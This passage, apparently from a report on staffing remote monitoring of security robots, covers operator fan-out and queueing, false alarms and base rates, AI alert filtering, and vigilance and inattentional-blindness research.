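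| Share of time each robot needs a person | Fan-out from the basic formula | Two or more of six robots need help | Two or more of eight robots need help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent | 20 | 3 percent of the time | 6 percent of the time |
| 10 percent | 10 | 11 percent of the time | 19 percent of the time |
| 20 percent | 5 | 34 percent of the time | 50 percent of the time |

These overlaps are underestimates, because the calculation assumes that a robot stops needing help after the usual time even if nobody has helped it. A robot stuck at a doorway stays stuck, and other robots may need help while it waits. A standard queueing model accounts for this. If the robots run for nine minutes on average and then need an average of one minute's help, with both times varying randomly, two or more need the operator at once 27 percent of the time with six robots and 45 percent with eight.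 The average wait for help is 43 seconds with six robots and 75 seconds with eight.

With these waits, Cummings and Mitchell's formula gives a fan-out of about six for the six-robot team and about five for the eight-robot team. If the 10 percent figure were right, one operator could just about manage six moving robots but not eight, even if they noticed every problem immediately. An intruder can walk about 100 metres in 75 seconds. Software that ranks possible intruders ahead of stuck robots, as the MDARS console did, would shorten the most important waits.

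### When robots need help for the same reason

Assuming that robots need help independently of one another can understate how many will need it at once. If eight robots each need help 10 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, the chance that all eight need it at a given moment is about one in 100 million. A network fault can stop all eight within a second. If the operator then restarts them one at a time, taking a minute for each, the last robot waits seven minutes and the average wait is three and a half.

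A storm can have a similar effect at one site, since rain and moving branches may set off alerts on every outdoor robot. Asylon gives an operator robots at several sites, which offers some protection because the weather is unlikely to be bad at all of them. This arrangement does not protect against a fault at the remote centre.

The overlap percentage can be misleading when robots tend to need help at the same time. If eight robots each need help 10 percent of the time, two or more will need it at once 19 percent of the time when their needs are independent, but only 10 percent of the time when all eight always need it together. Overlaps are less frequent in the second case, but each one involves all eight robots. A remote centre should therefore record how long the robots wait as well as how often their needs overlap.

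An intruder can trigger separate alerts from a fence sensor, a robot and a drone, and the operator has to recognise that all three concern the same event. The response can also take much longer than an ordinary intervention. The Asylon pilot who spotted the train robbery, for example, also had to make sure that the client and the police were told. If a similar incident occupied an operator for 20 minutes, about six of the other seven robots in the example would need help before it ended. A second operator would have to take them over, or they would have to stop safely and wait.

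### What happened when researchers added robots

In *RoboLeader* (2010), Chen, Barnes and colleagues ran the experiment closest to watching patrol video. Thirty people supervised four simulated ground robots in one half-hour scenario and eight in another. The robots followed planned routes, and the participants searched the video for ten armed insurgents and ten improvised bombs, which the robots could not recognise themselves. Half the participants had a software agent, RoboLeader, that suggested new routes when something blocked a robot's way.

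| Average result | Four robots | Eight robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets found out of 20, without the agent | 15.0 | 12.3 |
| Targets found out of 20, with the agent | 15.4 | 12.5 |
| Situation-awareness score, without the agent | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Situation-awareness score, with the agent | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Doubling the number of robots raised the average number of missed targets from 5.0 to 7.7 for participants without the agent. It also roughly halved scores on questions such as which robot was closest to a given place. The agent shortened missions by about three minutes but did not significantly improve detection, probably because it helped plan routes but participants still had to watch all the video.

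*Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) provides better evidence on response times. Twelve people had eight minutes to collect objects from a maze using teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots. For each object, the operator also had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something on video. Robots still in the maze at the end counted as lost.

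The average wait after a robot reached its goal rose from 9 seconds with two robots to 27 with four, 45 with six and 68 with eight. In the largest teams, each robot spent about half its time waiting. The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off, but participants lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the best team size for this task was between four and six robots.

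Neither formula predicted this well. The basic one gave a fan-out of a little over two with measurements from two-robot teams and 4.3 with those from eight-robot teams. Operators with only two robots often stepped in before a robot had finished its task, which made its neglect time look shorter. A small pilot could therefore underestimate how many robots an operator can manage. The formula that included waits gave more consistent predictions, but they were too low, at under two robots for every team size.

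The waiting-time formula was probably too pessimistic because a waiting robot in the maze did the team little harm. Larger teams could still collect more objects even though each robot was idle for longer. On a security patrol, the harm from waiting varies widely. A robot stopped at a kerb in an empty car park can wait a few minutes, but one with a stranger on camera needs attention sooner. The formula treats the two waits as equal, so an employer should judge a ratio of robots to operators mainly by how long urgent alerts wait.

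Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009), in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, found a higher limit in a simulated search-and-rescue task. Performance improved as the team grew from four robots to eight, then fell at twelve. Workload rose with each increase, while the amount achieved per robot fell. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, concluded that navigation was the limiting factor in this kind of work and that robots should handle it, leaving people to search for and identify targets.

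That supports Asylon's division of labour, but only up to a point. In the RoboLeader experiment, the robots already followed their own routes, yet people still missed more targets with eight robots than with four. Automating navigation gives operators more time to watch, but how much they can watch then limits how many robots they can supervise. Detection software could raise that limit if the employer accepts that the software will miss some events.

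Some researchers question whether the limit is as low as these experiments suggest. IEEE Spectrum describes work for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on large swarms of drones and ground robots that can look for new fires and hot spots while a person reassigns them between tasks. A person can send many robots to an area with one order, but usually has to check suspicious pictures one at a time to decide, for example, whether a man at a fence belongs there.

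None of these experiments used security robots or professional remote operators. The participants had little training, and their sessions were much busier than a normal night patrol, with 20 targets in half an hour in the RoboLeader study. An experienced Asylon operator on a quiet night can probably handle more robots than they could. But the results are a reason for caution about busy periods, when a site depends most on the operator.

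### Petroleum sites and the fixed ratio

Planners sometimes set the ratio of people to robots before they calculate anything else. Khatim and Arief (2026), in *Optimized Human-Robot Co-Dispatch Planning for Petro-Site Surveillance under Varying Criticalities*, model the security of a large petroleum complex in Saudi Arabia. Their program calculates where to build command centres and how many people and robots to put in each, at the lowest cost. The plan must cover all 50 sites, meet response-time limits and include at least a set number of people per robot.

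One study models the cost of having one person for every three, five or ten robots. The total falls from $692,450 with one person for every three robots to $508,000 with one for every ten, a saving of 27 percent. The layout draws on real geography, but the operating figures are synthetic, so the dollar amounts mean little outside the model.

The ratio alone does not explain the saving, either. The 1:10 scenario also assumes that robots cost 20 percent less and changes the mix of people and robots that each site requires. The ratio probably hardly mattered, because both plans employ more people than they need to supervise the robots. In the 1:3 scenario, the cheapest plan employs 149 people, although its 207 robots would need only 69 supervisors. In the 1:10 scenario, the plan employs 98 people, and its 256 robots would need 26 supervisors. The separate rules on how much human work each site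 needs seem to have determined the number of staff.

Khatim and Arief's model assumes that one person can supervise ten robots, so it cannot show whether this is true. The model also requires complete coverage, so no plan can miss an intruder because its operators are overloaded. Khatim and Arief acknowledge that they leave out workload, trust and periods when the robots' autonomy is degraded, but they consider a fixed ratio good enough for early planning. That is reasonable for comparing building sites, but the 1:10 scenario is not evidence that a 1:10 ratio is safe.

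### Why a low average workload is not enough

A vendor can't justify its ratio of robots to operators just by showing that operators are busy for a small part of the shift. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots learning to handle objects, measured how much help one robot needed on each of four tasks and estimated that one person supervising ten robots would be busy for between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of the time. The paper warns that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

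The highest of the four figures comes from a robot that needed 42 seconds of help in about 23 minutes. If ten such robots each needed their 42 seconds at the same moment, the last would wait more than six minutes, even though the operator would be busy for about 31 percent of the whole period. The researchers suggest staggering the robots' work to avoid such peaks, but did not test this. Patrol robots could set off at different times so that they do not all reach a difficult doorway together, but this would not help when a storm or a network fault affects them all at once.

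Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the queueing example, an operator with six robots is busy only 56 percent of the time, yet during more than a quarter of the shift at least one robot is waiting. Keeping the operator's average below 70 percent is a sensible minimum requirement, but it does not guarantee a quick response to any particular alert.

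Operators' own reports may not reveal the problem either. In the RoboLeader experiment, participants rated their workload at 64 with four robots and 69 with eight, an increase of about 8 percent, while the number of targets they missed rose by more than half. People can miss things without feeling much busier, since the screen doesn't show what they have missed. Spare time does not necessarily help, because operators get bored on quiet shifts, and the longest waits in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment occurred while the operators were doing nothing else.

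An employer comparing vendors should ask how long urgent alerts waited on the busiest nights and how many robots each operator had on patrol at the time. It can also test the vendor's answer by staging an intrusion at one site while the operator is dealing with a problem at another.

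## False alarms and why operators stop answering them

On a quiet site, nearly all alerts are false, even with good detection software, because real events are so rare. Urgent alerts go unanswered for longer while the operator checks the false ones. Operators who notice that most alerts are false may start to answer slowly or not at all, and vendors now sell software that dismisses alerts before an operator sees them.

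### Why most alerts are false

The share of alerts that are real depends on the software's hit rate, its false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is the proportion of scenes that contain a real event. Engineers call this share the positive predictive value:

share of alerts that are real = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose a robot's software assesses 10,000 scenes in a shift, and two of them contain a real event. The software detects 95 percent of real events and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other scenes. On average, the operator gets 1.9 real alerts and about 100 false ones, so under 2 percent of the alerts are real. An operator who sees only the alerts will find the software wrong almost every time, even though it classifies 99 percent of scenes correctly.

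In an eight-hour shift, this robot would raise an alert about every five minutes. An operator overseeing eight such robots would get an alert every 35 seconds. If checking each one took 30 seconds, the operator would have almost no time left to drive robots or phone customers.

Detecting more real events barely changes the share of alerts that are real. Even software that caught every real event would leave it just under 2 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth helps much more. The operator then gets about 12 alerts in a shift instead of 102, and 16 percent of them are real. That makes the job much easier, although most alerts are still false.

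It also matters whether the vendor achieves the lower rate with a better sensor or just a higher threshold, because a higher threshold misses more real events. The third row of the table shows this effect under the standard textbook model, in which readings from empty scenes and from real events follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Software | Real alerts per shift | False alerts per shift | Share of alerts that are real |
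| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 percent detection, 1 percent false alarms | 1.9 | 100 | 2 percent |
| Better sensor: 95 percent detection, 0.1 percent false alarms | 1.9 | 10 | 16 percent |
| Same sensor, higher threshold: 81 percent detection, 0.1 percent false alarms | 1.6 | 10 | 14 percent |
| Much better sensor: 95 percent detection, 0.01 percent false alarms | 1.9 | 1 | 66 percent |

Other warning systems have this problem too. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings.

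The base rate also makes product demonstrations misleading. If an actor climbs the fence in one scene out of ten, 91 percent of the same software's alerts will be real. In an empty car park, where intruders are much rarer, a far smaller share will be real, and a buyer who saw the demonstration will think the robot has broken.

### Where to set the threshold

Designers usually choose a sensitive threshold because they consider a miss much costlier than a false alarm. A missed intruder may empty a warehouse, while a false alarm takes up a minute of the operator's time. Signal detection theory turns this reasoning into a rule. For each scene, the software estimates how much likelier its readings would be if a real event were under way than if nothing were happening. It should raise an alert when that ratio exceeds

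β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the base rate. (The full version also counts the benefits of hits and correct rejections.)

In the example, p is two in 10,000. If both errors cost the same, β is 4,999, so the software should stay silent unless its readings are about 5,000 times as likely during a real event as in an empty scene. If a miss costs $50,000 and a false alarm costs $5, β is 0.5, so the software should raise an alert even when its readings are almost twice as likely in an empty scene as during a real event. With the same sensor and bell curves, the software would catch about 98 percent of real events at this threshold and produce about 350 false alarms per shift.

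The best threshold therefore depends heavily on costs that nobody knows well. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov et al., 2026) notes that designers have had little guidance beyond the assumption that people weigh both errors equally. The party that sets the threshold also may not pay for both errors. Asylon employs the operators who check its robots' alerts, so false alarms cost it money. A vendor whose alerts go directly to the customer's control room, as at the Kuala Lumpur bus terminal, has less reason to reduce them.

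The rule also counts the minute that each false alarm takes, but not how false alarms affect the operator's response to later alerts. Suppose, for illustration, that operators properly check 60 percent of alerts when they get 100 false ones in a shift, and 90 percent when they get ten. They would then properly check 57 percent of real events with the sensitive setting in the first row of the table, and 73 percent with the stricter one in the third row. The stricter setting would be better for the site, even though the software misses nearly four times as many events.

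### Compliance and reliance

In the early 2000s, the ergonomics researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting when a system raises an alert, from reliance, which means refraining from action or checks when it is silent. The distinction helps predict how false alarms and misses will affect an operator. A remote operator who monitors by exception has to do both, complying by opening the video after an alert and relying on the robot by leaving its feed unwatched while it is silent.

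Meyer argued that compliance should depend on how often alerts are real, and reliance on how often nothing is happening when the system is silent. These rates can differ greatly. In the example, fewer than one alert in 50 is real, but only about one silence in 100,000 coincides with a real event. The operator therefore has good reason to doubt any given alert but almost none to doubt a silence, even though the software misses one real event in 20.

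If compliance and reliance were fully independent, false alarms would weaken only the operator's response to alerts, and misses only their willingness to leave the robot alone. A designer could then choose which of the two to protect. Experiments support the distinction between compliance and reliance, but their results conflict on whether the two are independent.

### The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory

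The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to answer alarms slowly, or ignore them, after earlier ones have proved false. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how a false alarm changes people's fear of a second, similar threat. His book *Cry Wolf* (1984) also covers protective behaviour under time pressure and attempts to restore a warning's credibility by explaining why earlier ones were false. His work established the effect as a subject for research, but fear of a threat is quite different from an operator's decision about whether to open a video.

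In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

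Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they prove true, is a poor strategy when people cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75 percent of alarms are true, a person who answers every alarm is right 75 percent of the time, while one who answers 75 percent of them at random is right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If only 25 percent are true, the same calculation favours ignoring every alarm, which no employer would want from a security operator. The calculation treats ignoring a true alarm and answering a false one as equally bad, which is not the case on a patrol.

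A remote operator can usually check an alert by looking at the video. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested how much difference this makes. In four experiments, 256 participants ran a simulated chemical plant and dealt with alarms about the quality of its product while doing other work. Throughout, the detector caught 80 percent of faulty products and raised a false alarm on 40 percent of good ones. The researchers changed only how often faults occurred, which varied the share of true alarms from 10 to 90 percent. The experiments therefore directly test what happens when the same detector moves to a quieter site.

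| Participants in the experiment | Could they check an alarm? | Response when 10 percent of alarms were true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 56 | No | Answered about 16 percent by the second half |
| 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | Checked almost all |
| 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | Checked most |
| 60 | Yes, but with an extra task to do | Ignored most |

When participants had no way to check whether an alarm was true, 16 of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less ignored more than nine alarms in ten. In the second experiment, participants could check, and nobody ignored that many. Making the check slower had little effect, but when participants were given another task, the cry-wolf effect (responding less to alarms because many are false) returned for the least reliable alarms.

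Participants were also more willing to risk an unnecessary response than a miss. In the second experiment, they checked nearly all alarms when 10 percent were true, but accepted most without checking when 90 percent were true. Ignoring an unchecked alarm in the first case was as likely to be wrong as accepting one in the second, and both errors carried the same penalty. A security employer would hope for that caution, but it took time. Participants whose alarms were true half the time or less completed about a fifth fewer of their other tasks than those in the first experiment.

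For security robots, the results suggest that access to video matters a great deal and that operators are most likely to ignore alerts when several robots need help. Staff in the Citizens Bank control room, who hear about events by phone, are in a weaker position than Asylon's analyst. But the participants were mostly students who worked for less than an hour, and even the least reliable alarms they received were true 10 percent of the time. These experiments don't show how people respond after months of alerts when 2 percent are real.

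### Do false alarms also weaken reliance?

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for system failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were right on 60 percent of the 80 trials. One of these alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The other raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

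Frequent false alarms reduced compliance. Students whose alarm often went off falsely took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect alarm. Students with no alarm reacted to failures in 0.91 seconds, so an alarm that often went off falsely was worse than none. Misses did not have this effect. Students whose alarm often missed failures responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds.

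The false alarms also affected students when the alarm was silent. On those trials they tracked the ball worse than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they were looking at the gauge. They didn't need to, because this alarm never missed a failure. An earlier eye-tracking study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, found a similar shift of attention, although Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that its statistical power was low.

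Their own experiment has weaknesses too. Each group had only eight students, and the false-alarm group heard an alarm on 72 of 80 trials, so the noise alone may have distracted its members. Failures also occurred on half the trials, far more often than on a normal patrol.

Manzey and colleagues did not find the same effect in their first experiment. Participants took no action when the light was green, even when nine out of ten alarms were false. But they had no information to check the green light against, so the experiment could not have detected divided attention. In the second experiment, participants could check green lights but rarely did so when false alarms were most common. The green light was also most reliable in those conditions, at 98 percent, so the result is inconclusive.

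In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer and two colleagues later tested whether the two responses are independent. Manzey and colleagues list the result among those that challenge Meyer's original view. On balance, false alarms probably weaken reliance when the operator can easily look at the underlying data, as a remote operator can.

An operator who distrusts the software and glances at feeds that have raised no alarm may catch something it missed. But the glances take attention away from the other robots, and false alarms, which prompt them, are a poor guide to where the software misses things.

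### False alarms outside the laboratory

Good field data from physical security is scarce. ASIS International's *Human and Tech Collaboration* describes teams that face thousands of alerts a day, with "extremely high false alarm rates in many facilities", but gives no measured rate. This description fits the base-rate calculation, but it is a general impression of control rooms rather than data on robots.

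More precise numbers come from other fields. Cyber security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67 percent of them and report that 83 percent are false, according to figures cited in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026). The figures come from Vectra AI, which sells products to deal with the problem. The paper also cites research that found between 85 and 99.4 percent of hospital alarms to be invalid. That research links false alarms to slower responses to real emergencies, though hospital staff have not stopped answering alarms altogether.

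People at work also ignore alerts more selectively than students do in a laboratory. Conklin and colleagues describe security analysts who learn to ignore whole classes of alerts that normal local activity explains. A remote operator could likewise ignore "person detected" alerts from a loading dock at 5 a.m. because the cleaners have always caused them. That saves time and is usually correct, but the operator could miss an intruder who enters there at that hour.

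The best evidence that false alarms cause harm comes from weather warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* finds that tornadoes kill and injure more people in American areas where a larger share of warnings are false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raises expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. False alarms affect casualties about as much as warning time does, so issuing warnings earlier might save nobody if more of them were false. Householders deciding whether to take shelter differ from paid operators, whose job is to respond, but the study measures the harm from false alarms, which the threshold rule leaves out.

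### Software that filters alerts before the operator

Because false alarms are common, vendors have begun to put a second layer of AI between the detector and the operator. Asylon announced DroneIQ Overwatch with the chipmaker NVIDIA on 23 March 2026 and expected to introduce it that year. The software continuously analyses the robots' live video and operational data and flags anomalies and defined security events for an analyst to review. It runs partly on the robot and partly in the cloud, according to Jacobs in *Asylon and NVIDIA Partner to Advance Robotic Physical AI*.

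The effect on security depends on what Asylon does with the time Overwatch saves. If each operator keeps six to eight robots, the software gives operators a second chance to notice something. If Asylon assigns more robots to each operator, operators will seldom see video that the software has not selected. The announcement gives no accuracy figure, so it is hard to know whether Overwatch would have selected the video of the train robbery.

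Cobalt Robotics, now called Cobalt AI, goes further and lets software close alarms by itself. Its product collects signals from cameras, sensors and door-access systems and sends each event to an AI "handler". Cobalt AI's *Cobalt Monitoring Intelligence* explains that the handler classifies the event's severity, checks schedules, compares the video with access records, and then resolves or escalates the event. The company claims the product resolves up to 94 percent of events "without an operator ever seeing them".

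TechIntelPro's *Brivo Integrates with Cobalt AI to Deliver Advanced Security Incident Management* gives the example of a tailgating alarm triggered when two people go through a door on one badge. The software detects on video that the second person is wearing a visitor's badge and that an employee is escorting them. It clears the alarm and sends the employee a reminder that guests must badge in too. This is probably the right decision nearly every time, but an intruder who wore a copied visitor's badge and chatted to an employee on the way in would look much the same, and no one in the control room would review the alarm.

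Cobalt AI's *Smarter Security Starts with a Deeper Commitment* promises that every critical security decision involves human judgement. This is compatible with the 94 percent claim only if the software first decides which events are critical. Cobalt AI's *Human-in-the-Loop Robotics Demonstrates the Power of Partnership* gives people a larger role, with robots finding the anomalies and a trained operator working out whether someone is an intruder or an employee working late.

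A filter can raise the share of alerts that are real, but it can also hide real events. Suppose a filter dismisses 94 percent of the alerts in the earlier example but passes on 90 percent of the real ones (an assumption, since Cobalt's claim is only about the volume of alerts). Over 100 shifts, the operator gets about 600 alerts instead of 10,200, and 28 percent of them are real instead of 2 percent. The experiments suggest that operators would answer these alerts much more readily. But of 200 real events, the detector misses ten and the filter hides another 19, so the share that reaches the operator falls from 95 to 86 percent.

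That may still be a good trade, because an overwhelmed operator could easily overlook more than 19 of the real alerts. But the operator could at least have seen those alerts, while the ones the filter wrongly removes never appear on the screen. The operator therefore can't tell from a quiet screen whether the filter is working well. The operator may also become less inclined to check, which is part of the wider problem of deferring to the robot.

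Vendors' accuracy figures do not resolve this. Cobalt AI advertises "99% accuracy in threat detection" for alarms that people verify after its AI screens them. If accuracy means the share of scenes classified correctly, software that never raised an alert would score 99.98 percent in the example. Cobalt AI's *Alarm Volume and Noise* reports up to 90 percent fewer alarms, but a filter could achieve that by dismissing alarms at random. An older page, Cobalt Robotics' *Cobalt’s new customer interface increases facility visibility*, has the heading "No false positives". It describes a screen that shows customers only the urgent events Cobalt escalates, so Cobalt's specialists still have to handle the false alarms.

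Customers report benefits. SecurityInformed reports that the monitoring company OneWatch, which uses the robot maker RAD's filter, SARA, has moved from watching hundreds of feeds to handling exceptions. A OneWatch representative said that false alarms no longer overwhelm its operators. That is believable, and operators can judge their own workload well, but they cannot report events that SARA never showed them. No independent test of Overwatch, Cobalt's filter or SARA appears to be public.

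An employer could test a filter by reviewing the alerts it dismissed. Cobalt says it keeps a searchable record of every alarm, including the reasoning and the action taken, which makes such a review possible. But the review would have to be large, because only about one dismissed alert in 500 is real in the example. A reviewer who checked 300 of them at random would probably find no real ones. They would need to check about 1,500 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, so staging a few intrusions would be quicker.

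## What long shifts do to an operator's attention

Filtering out false alarms can leave remote operators with long stretches in which nothing happens. In the earlier example, eight robots with unfiltered software produce an alert every 35 seconds. A filter that dismisses 94 percent of alerts reduces that to about one every ten minutes. If each takes 30 seconds to check, alerts fill about 5 percent of an eight-hour shift. The operator spends the rest driving robots, phoning customers and waiting, often in the middle of the night.

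Three processes can make an operator miss something during such a shift. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to detect fewer rare events, or to detect them more slowly, as time on watch increases. Fatigue builds up over hours of work and gets worse at night or after too little sleep. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, even on a short watch.

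| Process | Main cause | When it sets in | Does a short break help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vigilance decrement | Watching continuously for something rare | Within minutes | Usually |
| Fatigue | Long hours, night work, lack of sleep | Over hours or days | A little |
| Low-prevalence effect | Targets that seldom appear | From the first minute | Probably not |

After an operator misses something, it is hard to tell whether the cause was fatigue, too long without a break, or the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss things that rarely appear. If an operator overlooks an intruder at 4 a.m., ten hours into a shift and 40 minutes after last leaving the desk, all three may have contributed. The employer still needs to know which matters most, because a shorter shift does little about the low-prevalence effect and a five-minute break can't replace a night's sleep.

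### Mackworth's clock

Research on the vigilance decrement began during the Second World War, when British airmen were using radar to hunt German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. The longer they watched, the more often they overlooked the blips that marked a submarine, even though they seemed highly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Vigilance* (2014), a review of research on sentry duty that Judi See wrote for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes his experiment.

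In Mackworth's two-hour sessions, a black pointer moved 0.3 inches around the edge of a blank clock face once a second. Occasionally it jumped 0.6 inches instead, and the participant had to press a key. Detections fell sharply between the first half-hour and the second, then more slowly until the end. In later research, the decline ended 20 to 35 minutes into a session, and at least half of it happened in the first 15 minutes.

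Laboratory studies since then have mostly copied four features of this task. It lasts at least half an hour without a break, the signals are faint but visible to anyone expecting them, they come rarely and unpredictably, and nothing the observer does affects when they appear. An operator who watches a robot's video throughout a patrol is in much the same position. A sentry in a guard tower is too, and may stand six-hour watches for weeks without seeing anything significant.

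A fall in detections can mean that observers have become worse at telling real events from harmless ones, or only that they have become more reluctant to report anything. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure of sensitivity called d′ (d-prime), where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Suppose an operator reports 80 percent of real events and 10 percent of harmless scenes in the first half-hour, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. An hour later, the operator reports only 60 percent of real events. If the false-alarm rate is still 10 percent, d′ has fallen to about 1.5 and the operator has become worse at telling real events from harmless scenes. If the false-alarm rate has dropped to 3 percent, d′ is still about 2.1 and the operator has only become more cautious. An employer who counts only detections would see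 the same decline in both cases. In the second case, asking operators to report doubtful events might be enough to fix it.

### Exhausted or bored?

According to See, there are a dozen major theories of the vigilance decrement, and none is completely satisfactory. Resource theory has the broadest support, and Hod (2026), in *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks*, still calls it the dominant explanation. The theory treats attention as a limited supply that watching uses up faster than the brain can restore. An observer watching a pointer has to keep deciding whether each movement is the one that matters, and many participants find this tiring and stressful, even though the task looks easy.

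Brain scans give resource theory some support, because they show changes in blood flow and metabolism as performance declines. See acknowledges that it is still unclear what the "resources" physically are. Parasuraman and colleagues asked people to watch video clips of somebody reaching for an object and to report when it was a weapon rather than a hairdryer. Participants' sense of their workload rose over time, but detection fell only when the picture was poor. Resource theory can explain that, since a blurred picture takes more effort to interpret. The result is also a reason to worry about coarse video like that in the Caltrans pilot.

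The main rival explanation is underload, the idea that watching demands so little that the observer's mind wanders and they miss signals. The criminologist Ray Surette argued that monitoring live CCTV can produce intense boredom. In 2015, Thomson, Besner and Smilek combined the two explanations, proposing that people gradually lose control of their attention rather than run out of it, so more of it goes to daydreams.

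The theories disagree most about how quiet nights affect someone supervising robots. If attention runs out with use, the operator should be more alert after an hour without alerts than after an hour of following several feeds through a storm, and adding another robot should speed up the decline. If boredom is the cause, the quiet hour is more dangerous, and an occasional robot stuck at a kerb may help the operator. The theories also imply different kinds of break, because a tired operator needs rest while a bored one may benefit more from a different task.

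Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment fits the boredom explanation better, because the longest waits came when operators were doing nothing else. But their sessions lasted only half an hour, and the operators may have overlooked problems because the display did not make the problems obvious. Both explanations could well be right at different times of the same night.

### Ninety minutes of CCTV footage

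Most evidence for the vigilance decrement comes from people with no professional monitoring experience. Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, tested 42 full-time CCTV operators. Each watched a 90-minute video and looked for four types of behaviour. According to See's description of an earlier paper, apparently on the same 42 operators, the footage showed realistic work at diamond-processing plants, and the targets included picking up a small object or kicking one to another spot.

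The professionals as a whole showed no vigilance decrement. The researchers then added 31 novices and divided the professionals into specialists and generalists by the type of surveillance they did at work. Novices and generalists got worse over time, while specialists held steady for the first hour and then improved. The generalists' decline had not shown up in the average for all the professionals.

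Across all 73 people, the detection rate was only 50 percent, and false alarms were common. This is more worrying for an employer than the decline over time, because breaks can at best keep operators performing as well as they did at the start. The many false alarms suggest that participants had trouble telling theft from ordinary work, and were not just reluctant to report things.

The specialists' late improvement is hard to explain with a simple version of resource theory, which would predict a decline. They may have learned what normal work looked like in this plant, or tried harder as the end approached. Employers may also have picked the most attentive people for specialist work, so we can't conclude that specialising makes people more vigilant. A remote operator who drives robots, phones customers and watches several sites is probably more like the generalists.

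Donald and Donald (2014), in *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, looked for outward signs that participants had stopped paying attention during the same kind of 90-minute task. Their sample also had 42 operators and 31 novices. Most participants' attention lapsed and returned during the task. Almost a quarter disengaged in the first half-hour, while a third showed no signs of disengagement. Disengagement was associated with lower detection rates.

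According to See, about 23 percent of the 42 professionals lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third. The peak in the second half-hour doesn't fit a steady decline in attention. Donald and Donald interpret the pattern as people managing their attention by taking short time-outs to cope with the task. That is plausible, and it would mean that operators take breaks whether or not the employer schedules them. But the link with missed targets could also run the other way, since people who can't follow the footage may stop trying. An observer relying on outward signs would also miss someone who faces the screen while thinking about something else.

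Real control rooms have more distractions than this experiment did. Donald's doctoral thesis, *Optimal characteristics of inserted graphic objects in stimulating CCTV operator vigilance*, cites several studies in which operators frequently did other things that took their attention off the displays. Remote robot operators have to do such things as part of the job.

### A pirate in the alley

An operator who is paying attention can also look straight at something unexpected but clearly visible and not notice it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, people counted passes between basketball players, and 56 percent of those shown a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game did not notice.

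Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, tried something similar with simulated CCTV. Their 171 participants were 84 infantry soldiers who regularly monitored CCTV as part of their duties and 87 students and university staff who had never done so. All of them had to describe any suspicious behaviour aloud, as if to a colleague on the way to the scene. Four people in an alley pushed one another around and appeared to do a drug deal, and one of them stole a bicycle. Meanwhile, a woman appeared in the background for nine seconds. She either put a parcel on the ground and left or, in the other version, wore a pirate costume with a parrot on her shoulder.

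Two-thirds of the participants did not notice her. The pirate was missed by 79 percent and the parcel by 55 percent. The participants' spoken descriptions showed a similar pattern, so they had not just seen her and forgotten. She was not hard to see either, since all 20 people told to look for her in a pilot test found her.

The parcel result is more useful to a security employer because CCTV operators are supposed to look for abandoned packages. More than half of the participants missed the parcel while describing another crime. Similarly, two people arguing at a gate could distract a remote operator from a third climbing the fence behind them. Detection software may help because it can flag the third person while the operator watches the other two.

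The soldiers' experience did not protect them, but they averaged only about 250 hours of it over several years, which a full-time operator exceeds in less than two months. Drew and colleagues tested people with far more relevant training by inserting a picture of a gorilla into a series of chest scans. Of the experienced radiologists searching for lung nodules, 83 percent missed the gorilla, compared with 100 percent of the untrained participants. Expertise seems to help a little, at least when the unexpected object has nothing to do with the task.

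### When almost nothing is a target

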